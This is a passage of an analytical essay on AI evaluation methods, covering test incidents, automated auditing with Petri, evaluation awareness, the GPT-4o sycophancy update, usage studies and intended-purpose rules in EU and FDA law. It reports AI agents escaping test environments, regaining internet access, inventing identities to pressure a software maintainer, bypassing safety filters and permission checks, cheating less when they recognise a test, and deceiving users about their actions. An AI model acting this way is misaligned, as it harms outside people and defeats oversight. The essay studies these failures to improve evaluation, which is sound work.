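A few weeks after the agents entered Hugging Face, AISI had its own incident during a test for dangerous capabilities. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and turning off the developers' filters. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people or organizations a total of 19 times. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person in charge. That person refused the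 code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 times AISI had run that model. This rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model behaves like this, because later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind. Some instructions also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that the people were real.

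Similar reports came from other tests. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), describes a Meta model still in development that hacked an outside system after a testing company set up the test wrongly.

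These incidents are a good reason to improve containment but a poor reason to delay such tests, though a critic could object that the tests caused them. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators removed the safeguards and supplied the tools, and at OpenAI they gave the agents problems that might have no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. AISI now limits internet access and plans to monitor its tests as they run. But this behavior isn't limited to such tests, since the OpenAI agents first got around the same kind of controls during training, in May, before the hacking tests that led to the break-in.

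The incidents support one claim made by the system-safety writers, that harm depends on the setting. A laboratory's test environment is a setting too, with its own network, permissions and staff. At OpenAI, agents had regained internet access by July 8, but the alert that led the company to the problem did not come until July 19.

### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI responded by tying its precautions to the stages of a model's life cycle. It stopped some training for two weeks, its first pause in development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI accepted that it needed to go beyond its existing framework and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

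OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out three stages, with a review before a model moves to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in isolated environments. When staff begin to use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behavior closely. When outsiders get access, OpenAI adds protection against large-scale misuse. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

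The stages differ in who can use the model and what it can access, not in what job it does. A reviewer can therefore judge at each stage whether the precautions are strong enough for the model's capabilities, long before anyone writes a product description. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

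The obvious weakness is that OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides how to act on the results. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI's separate legal compliance policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to models it has released and only in some cases to models it uses internally, so a research model like the one in July could easily fall outside it.

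### What a list of threats leaves out

A list of threats could narrow an evaluator's attention, as Scriven feared a list of goals would. If testers check for hacking, biology and persuasion skills, they may miss a harm that nobody has written a threat model for.

One set of coverage figures seems to support this worry. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites other researchers' analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks, sorted by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the law, 61.6 percent concerned a model's tendency to invent facts and 31.2 percent concerned how reliably it performs. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously.

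These gaps exist in general benchmarks, not in lists of threats. Shanghai AI Lab's seven areas include self-replication and uncontrolled AI research because the laboratory began from severe outcomes. The figures are therefore better evidence for having a threat list than against it. They also show that a large collection of questions can be far from complete.

AISI's incident is better evidence of tunnel vision. Its evaluators were measuring whether agents could solve a hacking challenge, and the score would not have recorded the invented identities. The institute found them because its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the network. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because it hadn't been clear that earlier models needed that instruction.

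Evaluators can reply that they add to the list as they learn. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that offers a model forbidden targets while it struggles with a very hard task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56 percent of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But on September 28 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered without permission with software that others rely on, and more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The tests set up different temptations, so both results can be right, but together they suggest that a good result on a test for the last known failure is weak evidence about a similar one.

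A better defense of the lists is that thorough tests take time. AISI needed five months to build one network, and a general search for surprises would not have produced comparable evidence about attacks on hardened companies. When a harm could be catastrophic, investigating one question thoroughly is more useful than investigating many superficially. This justifies a short list of severe threats, but only alongside a more open-ended search, which evaluators can start with records they already have. Since the incident, AISI has been reviewing its past tests for similar behavior that nobody noticed at the time.

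## Finding effects nobody planned for: open-ended tests and records of real use

Four practices in AI evaluation resemble goal-free evaluation. In an automated audit, one AI model tests another in invented situations. In a spot check, experienced staff talk to a new model without a script. In a study of use, researchers sort large numbers of real conversations by topic. In a search of records, people or software go through logs of what models have already done.

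| Practice | Does the evaluator know the developer's aims? | Are the effects real? | What counts as bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-free evaluation | No, a screener removes them | Yes | Failing to meet people's needs |
| Automated audit | Usually | Real behavior, simulated consequences | A list of unwanted behaviors |
| Spot check | Yes, in detail | Real behavior, but no outside users | The tester's judgment and the developer's rules |
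| Study of use | Usually | Real use, but effects seldom visible | Usually no standard |
| Search of records | Usually | Often | Signs of trouble chosen in advance |

These practices resemble Scriven's method mainly because they can reveal things that nobody set out to measure. Unlike his method, none of them hides the developer's aims from the evaluator or judges the results by people's needs.

### How an automated audit works

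In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free auditing tool that it has used on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher first writes a seed instruction describing a situation to explore. For example, the seed might make the tested model, called the target, a charity's bookkeeping assistant and have it come across invoices suggesting that the director is stealing. The researcher wants to know whether the target will tell an outsider without being asked.

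A second model, the auditor, writes the target's instructions and the user's messages, invents tools such as an email account, and supplies fake results when the target uses them. In Anthropic's design, the auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach, or write the opening words of the target's reply. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on each behavior in a fixed list. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the seeds.

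The tests behind Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds. Each of two auditors ran every seed once, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript. Anthropic's audits of its own models are larger. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 behaviors.

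Some findings concern actions no user had requested. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* quotes Petri's researchers on models that tried on their own initiative to disclose an organization's apparent wrongdoing. The researchers thought this generally inappropriate for current systems, partly because a confused model could leak private information. In the 2026 tests, Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Researchers who read its transcripts found that it repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned. Reading transcripts is the part of an audit most like Scriven's method, because a reader can notice a pattern that isn't on the judge's list.

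### How goals return in the seeds and scores

Each Petri seed is meant to draw out a particular behavior, even though it doesn't come from a developer's product description. Anthropic advises researchers to brainstorm widely, including situations that aren't yet plausible, and then drop any seed that doesn't have a clear target or is unlikely to produce an informative result. This saves money, but it may also remove some of the scenarios most likely to produce surprises. The judge's list narrows the search further. Alkin's complaint applies here, since the auditors have replaced the developer's goals with their own worries.

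The mix of seeds also affects the scores. Suppose 20 of the 181 seeds give the target a chance to deceive the user, and it does so in half of them. If each deception scores 1 and everything else scores 0, its average is about 0.055. With 40 such seeds out of 181, the same model would average about 0.11. Anthropic calls the mix "largely arbitrary" and says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

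Petri's third version combines this broad search with Bloom, a tool for studying one chosen behavior in depth. Anthropic has handed the project to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, to keep it independent of any AI developer. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, now collaborates on the project. This partly meets Youker and Ingraham's requirement that a goal-free evaluator be independent, but it doesn't provide the screener they also require. Anthropic still runs most of the tests of its own models.

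### When the target recognizes a test

A model that recognizes an audit may behave better than it would in real use. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a program that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. With both changes, signs that Claude models had recognized the test fell by a median of 47.3 percent. But several models also took fewer actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities for misbehavior now came later, among mundane material, and the models missed them. A better score can therefore mean either that the model declined to misbehave or that it missed the opportunity.

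Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how often a judge found an audit transcript more realistic than one from real use. A perfect imitation would be chosen half the time, but Petri's coding audits were chosen 4.6 percent of the time. The figure rose to 32.8 percent when the researchers gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. The rate at which the tested models gamed their tasks didn't change significantly, which suggests that the less realistic audits hadn't distorted that result much. An add-on to Petri called Dish now runs audits with a model's real instructions and the software it is deployed in.

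Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds more generally, an evaluator whose test looks like a test would see only about a fifth of the cheating that would otherwise occur.

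Anthropic has looked for the same problem inside its models. In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, it found evidence that awareness of being tested had influenced a specific choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Another forum writer, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behavior changed. This is a serious gap, because the 43 percent figure doesn't show whether the model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test.

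### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model it was using in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

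OpenAI had run automatic tests of the update's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

OpenAI's experts also spent a lot of time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said it "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

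The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers, and the A/B test used similar ratings to judge the result. Scriven's distinction between what people want and what they need applies here. A man about to quit his job in anger may want to hear that he is brave, but he may need someone to ask how he will pay the rent.

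OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday knew something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavior problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions, and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

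The case is a good argument for unscripted testing, but it gives little reason to hide goals from evaluators. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. A goal-based evaluator working through the Model Spec could have written a test for sycophancy. The experts who sensed a problem also knew the document thoroughly, so they had not been screened from the goals.

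It's harder to say how much weight a vague feeling deserves, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that caused no trouble. GPT-4o had received only five major updates in ChatGPT since its launch a year earlier, so even a complete record would be short.

### What people use the models for

Once a public chatbot is in use, its developer can study the conversations to learn what people use it for. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, did this for the period up to July 2025 in *How People Use ChatGPT*. As United Nations University explains, AI models removed personal information and sorted more than a million conversations, and no person read the messages. Some of the data were available only as results for groups of at least 100 users.

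*What ChatGPT Users Want* lists the leading uses as practical guidance (28.3 percent), writing (28.1 percent) and seeking information (21.3 percent). About 73 percent of messages were probably unrelated to work. By August 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three uses led. Making, finding or analyzing images and other media accounted for 7.8 percent of messages.

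In its June 2026 report on Claude, Anthropic (2026) classed about 35 percent of weekday conversations and just under 50 percent of weekend conversations as personal. Conversations most often produced explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent), and guidance (11 percent).

Figures like these come close to supplying a purpose after the fact, because they give the evaluator an estimate of the input distribution that she can use to choose or weight her tests. They also show how quickly an estimate becomes outdated. Anthropic (2026) found that between November 2025 and February 2026 coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of Claude conversations, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. At this level of detail, a test set built on November's mix would still have matched February's use fairly well, because personal use had become only 1.2 times as common.

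Narrower topics can change much faster. On April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Suppose an evaluator draws 3,000 tests from an average day in May and sees no failures. Her upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 percent for such a day, but at least 0.8 percent for April 14, because any failures could all involve tax. Claude's use is also spreading over more tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of its traffic.

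### What usage records miss

These studies show what people ask for but seldom what happens to them afterwards. If a category called "practical guidance" includes both recipes and the question about warm insulin, we can't tell from its share of requests whether anyone injected a spoiled dose. The records also don't include people harmed by someone else's use, such as fraud victims.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions, and in April 2026 it began a survey. Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's answers to their usage and found, for example, that early-career workers were the most concerned about losing their jobs. Asking people how a technology affects them is much closer to what goal-free evaluators do. But the respondents were all fairly regular Claude users, and about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with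 4 percent of American workers.

A small share of conversations can also be a large number. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that 1.9 percent of ChatGPT conversations in the 2025 study concerned relationships, feelings or personal reflection, which OpenAI's researchers called "fairly small". At 2.5 billion messages a day, the same share would be about 47 million messages. Four months before the study came out, OpenAI had said that one of its biggest lessons from the sycophantic update was the growing use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

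Privacy rules make rare cases harder to see. If researchers can get results only for groups of 100 or more, a failure that harms 40 people won't appear as a separate result. The privacy is probably worth this loss of detail in a study of general use, but a safety team also needs a way to investigate individual cases.

Records of real use leave out some uses entirely. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming product, so it probably understates business and technical use. Anthropic's figures for programmers' access cover only traffic sent directly to Anthropic. When people run a downloadable model on their own computers, its developer receives no conversations to study.

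### Searching records for rare events

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Such events are far too rare to appear in a table of common uses. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth in a set of transcripts the first search had missed, from tests that also had internet access.

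Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding the known cases again is reassuring, but four is a small number to judge a search by. A search with only an 80 percent chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 41 percent of the time.

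The search was very large but not open-ended, because Anthropic was looking for a specific kind of event. It could have missed a transcript in which Claude encouraged somebody's delusion, because such a transcript would show no sign of unauthorized access.

### Effects that haven't happened yet

Goal-free evaluators study effects that have already occurred, but a laboratory deciding whether to release a model has to predict effects on people who haven't used it yet. An audit lets the laboratory examine real model behavior, but the charity example is simulated, so no real director loses his job and no real newspaper receives a leak. The laboratory still has to infer how the model will behave outside the simulation and what harm that behavior would cause.

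Rare behavior is particularly hard to predict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results from monitoring Anthropic staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and in very rare cases it started other agents with permission checks turned off. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs.

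If each of 2,300 audit sessions had a 0.01 percent chance of producing such an event, there would be only about a 21 percent chance of observing one in the whole audit. Auditors can raise that chance by tempting the target to misbehave, but only in ways they have thought of. Ordinary use includes temptations nobody designed, such as a permission check that happens to be broken.

Observed events can also correct a prediction. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later re-examined the nine runs in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people or organizations, to learn more about the model. Safety evaluators can learn a lot from such incidents, but only after something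 has gone wrong.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can observe some effects instead of predicting them by releasing a model to a few people first. Suppose the model seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of producing a case in its first week. The developer should expect ten cases a week with a million users and 5,000 with 500 million. If the developer recognizes the harm at a million users and stops expanding the release, it prevents most of the cases.

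The early stages can also show what caused an effect if the developer randomly assigns people to the old or new version. Those with the old version form the comparison group that goal-free evaluators seldom have. The GPT-4o update had been through such a trial, but the trial failed because OpenAI measured whether users were pleased, and adding more users wouldn't have corrected this. A short trial also misses slow harms, such as a student losing the ability to do algebra without help.

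Developers often choose early users because they seem trustworthy or have an urgent need. Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The commentary *Claude Mythos* calls this the first such case since GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that turned out to be harmless. Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, so limiting access gave defenders time to repair them. Anthropic assessed the model's alignment before its staff began using it, then collected reports from pilot use.

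Its successor came out in two forms, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that passed some requests to an older model. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards removed and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By November, organizations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

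These restrictions reduce misuse, but they also make the early evidence less representative. Cyberdefenders are unlikely to attack a power company, and their work gives little information about how the model responds to a lonely teenager. The k in the earlier bound could be enormous for both kinds of conversation. Staged release also depends on being able to reverse a release. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but a developer that has published a model's parameters can't recall the copies.

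### Hiding a famous product's aims

Any competent evaluator already knows roughly what ChatGPT is for, but the aims of a particular update are much easier to hide. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. A screener could have kept this from the testers, given them the old and new versions in random order without labels, and asked them to describe any difference that might matter to a user.

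This would also have kept testers from favoring the new version just because they knew colleagues had worked on it. It might not have led them to recognize the flattery, but trying it would have taken little effort. OpenAI could then have compared the testers' notes with its list of intended changes and investigated anything not on the list.

An AI auditor is easier to screen in one respect, because it can begin each session with no memory of the last and a researcher can control what its instructions mention. But its training data may still include the developer's published aims, and an auditor from the same company as the target may share the target's blind spots. Petri 2.0 reduced the second problem by using auditors from two companies and judges from three. Screening would have to start with the people who write the seeds, because they know what the developers want and what other researchers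 fear.

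## How the law gives a general-purpose system a purpose

Product law starts from what a producer says its product is for, which Scriven told evaluators to ignore. A company that sells a kettle for boiling water has to show that the kettle does this safely. If the company advertises the same kettle to clinics for sterilizing instruments, it also has to meet the rules for medical equipment. The kettle needs different tests because the company has described its purpose differently.

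Taking a product's purpose from its provider's description works for kettles because nearly everyone who buys one uses it to boil water. A chat model can do hundreds of jobs. Its provider can name one, all or none of them, and people will use it for whatever they like. Lawmakers and regulators therefore have to decide how much weight to give the provider's description.

### Intended purpose in the AI Act

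The European Union's AI Act defines the intended purpose of an AI system as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The evidence of this purpose is what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising, sales material, other statements and technical documents.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contrast the intended purpose with "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In the Act, that term means a use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behavior or interaction with other systems that the provider could reasonably foresee. A person can misuse a system in this sense without doing anything wrong, as the man did when he asked the parcel company's assistant about his warm insulin.

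A system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk, the category that carries most of the Act's duties. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product, as with some software for robot-assisted surgery. Or its provider can intend it for a use that the Act lists under one of eight areas, including education and the administration of justice. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives sorting job applications, scoring exams and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, so the bank that adapted a chat model to predict loan defaults would probably have a high-risk system.

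The purpose then determines what the provider has to test. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must consider the risks of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. It must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance to suit the intended purpose. This is close to Tyler's procedure, because the provider sets the objective first and derives the tests from it.

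### Purpose for systems, capability for models

Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

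| | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Mainly the use that the provider intends | How capable the model is |
| What the provider has to examine | Risks in that use and in foreseeable misuse | Large-scale risks, whatever the use |
| When the duties apply | From December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products | Since August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

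The developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. The tests are much the same as those that laboratories run for dangerous capabilities, and they require a threat model but no declared use.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 those bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management. So the duties based on capability already apply, but the high-risk rules, which are based on purpose, don't yet.

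Duties based on capability also depend on what companies declare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by some researchers and members of the European Parliament, which complains that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own statements. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. These would be easier to verify than a company's intentions, because a regulator can test a model's hacking ability but can only compare a company's account of its aims with other documents.

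### A system presented as good for everything

In paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, published in May 2026, the Commission rejects a literal reading of the definition for systems with broad uses. Under that reading, a provider that never mentions job applications would not intend its system for sorting them.

The Commission looks at all the provider's material together, including contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If this material presents the system as broadly applicable, and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. The Commission adds that this applies particularly where the system is capable of such uses and people can be expected to try them.

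Suppose a company sells an office assistant that "helps with any task at work". Its terms don't mention hiring, but the assistant can rank job applications and managers will predictably ask it to. Under paragraph 12 the assistant is high-risk. Adding a line to the terms that forbids use in hiring isn't enough if the company's website still shows a manager using the assistant to choose candidates. To avoid the classification, the company has to remove the example and state the exclusion clearly and concretely in all its material.

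The presumption seems fair, because the provider controls the wording and can exclude a use more easily than anyone else. But it is somewhat at odds with the Act's distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, because a use that the provider never mentioned, and that is merely foreseeable, looks more like the second. The Commission's answer has to be that broad marketing is a statement of intent, since "any task at work" includes ranking applicants. That is convincing for a company that makes such a claim, but less so for one that offers a plain chat window with a modest description and forgets to list exclusions.

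Paragraph 12 also gives the evaluator a finite list of uses that matter, which she lacked before. By the 3/n rule, showing that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1 percent for one use in each of the eight areas would take about 24,000 tests without a failure, which a large laboratory could manage.

The harder problem is deciding what to put in the tests. The definition of intended purpose includes the specific context of use, and a legal presumption can't supply that context. If the Commission treats an office assistant as intended for credit scoring, its provider still doesn't know which lender will use it, who the applicants are or what the lender loses from each kind of mistake. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) raises the same difficulty about discrimination. It concludes that lawmakers can't set a maximum accuracy gap between groups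 when nobody knows the use, and proposes duties to gather and disclose information instead. Many providers will probably find it easier to exclude high-risk uses than to test for them.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended its consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Uuk's November 24 newsletter covers the Commission's recent steps under the Act but doesn't list adoption of the guidelines, so paragraph 12 could still change.

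### When a customer changes the purpose

Article 25 covers cases where a customer uses a system for hiring even though its provider has consistently excluded this use. A company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards.

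Suppose the parcel company's personnel department pastes 200 applications for driving jobs into the customer-service assistant and asks it for the best ten. Nobody has altered the software, but the company is now using it to select employees. If this counts as changing the purpose, the company has to assess the risks, test the assistant for hiring and document the results.

This gives the work to the party that knows the most about the use, including the jobs, the applicants and how much weight a manager gives to the ranking. But the parcel company knows little about how the laboratory trained the model, and the personnel department may not realize that it has become a provider. Article 25 generally requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion therefore frees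 the original provider from both testing the system for hiring and helping the customer test it.

Wang and colleagues expect disputes over who changed what. American law on defective parts assumes that a court can consider a part, such as a car's brake, separately from the finished product. Once a customer has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the customer's contribution from the developer's. Courts would have to trace each change and its connection to the harm, which would make cases longer and more expensive. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

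An AI agent can also depart from its purpose without anyone changing it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine at a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and said it would deliver products in person. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it gave away a PlayStation, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

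The purpose was extremely narrow, but it didn't prevent any of this. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on an unstated assumption that providers can set meaningful bounds on a system when they deploy it, and that agents make this assumption harder to sustain. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines do cover linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would include several agents that together screen job applicants, but not a single agent that has a harmless purpose and acts outside it.

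### Two health products in the United States

American law on medical devices uses the term "intended use". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) gives the statutory definition, under which a product is a medical device if, among other possibilities, it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its treatment or prevention. The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease. The FDA can use a company's labels, advertising and other statements to decide what the company intends.

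Two products show how much a product's stated purpose matters. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health for health questions but says it isn't meant for diagnosis. UpDoc, by contrast, has FDA clearance for one task in diabetes care. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) dates the clearance to December 23, 2025, and describes the product as a narrow function supervised by a clinician. Patients talk with a language model, but a fixed protocol governs the medical part.

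Like evaluators of the credit model, evaluators of UpDoc know the task and have a right answer to check against, which the protocol determines from each patient's data. ChatGPT Health has no comparable task or protocol to test against, but a person with diabetes can still ask it how to adjust a dose. Suppose 100 million people use a general health chatbot each week and one in 10,000 asks about an insulin dose. Then 10,000 people a week would use the chatbot for a task its maker disclaims, while a specialist product might have only 2,000 patients in total.

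The FDA's figures on mental health suggest how common such products are. Tens of thousands of apps offer to monitor or support mental health. By November 2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, none of them for mental health. It had also authorized fewer than 20 digital mental health devices that don't use AI. Companies sell most other mental health apps as wellness products, which the FDA doesn't review. This doesn't prove that they chose their wording to avoid review, since an app that teaches breathing exercises may just be a wellness app. But the FDA acknowledges that users may not know the difference between a wellness app and a medical device.

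### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until October 19. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't change any rule. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the paper's list of risks includes "uncertainty in the bounds of a device's intended use". The FDA usually expects tests on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but it recognizes that these devices may have too wide a range of them for that.

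Its proposed alternative is modeled on how doctors qualify. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and judgment, without testing her on every case she might meet, and then supervise her practice. Similarly, a manufacturer would first run its device through standard tests of clinical knowledge, safety and communication. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device alongside normal care without letting its answers affect patients. The manufacturer would have to test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not just the underlying model.

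The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would require less evidence. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, would require more, even if the device only provides information.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes conversations that begin with general information and gradually become directive. A user might ask what a normal blood sugar level is, then mention her own reading, and ten messages later be told how many units of insulin to inject. No single message marks the point where the device left its intended use. Innolitics adds that the FDA would judge the substance of an answer, so a reminder to talk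 to a doctor wouldn't make the answer less directive. In paragraph 12, the Commission takes much the same view of disclaimers.

One of the proposed tests measures whether a device stays within its scope. Testers would try to draw it outside that scope with deceptive prompts, emotional appeals and long conversations, and would also mark it down for refusing questions it should answer. This seems better than taking the provider's statement of intended purpose on trust, because it lets others check that statement.

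The test would apply only to medical devices, though, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't explain when a generative AI function becomes a device. A company that says its product isn't for diagnosis might therefore never have to show how often the product diagnoses people.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) also criticizes the FDA for not discussing how manufacturers should work out the requirements from which they set pass marks for devices with such varied outputs. Lenz thinks this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing. She has a point, since even a realistic test can't be marked until someone has defined a good output.

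The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, welcomes this trade as cheaper for manufacturers and more informative for the FDA. Lenz says that, in her experience, the FDA has been reluctant to make it for other devices. Monitoring shows what people actually ask, which no test before release can, but clinicians who review only a small sample of conversations will usually miss rare dangers.

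### What a provider gains by declaring less

In both legal systems, the more purposes a provider declares for its product, the more duties it can take on. This gives makers of general and specialist products different incentives.

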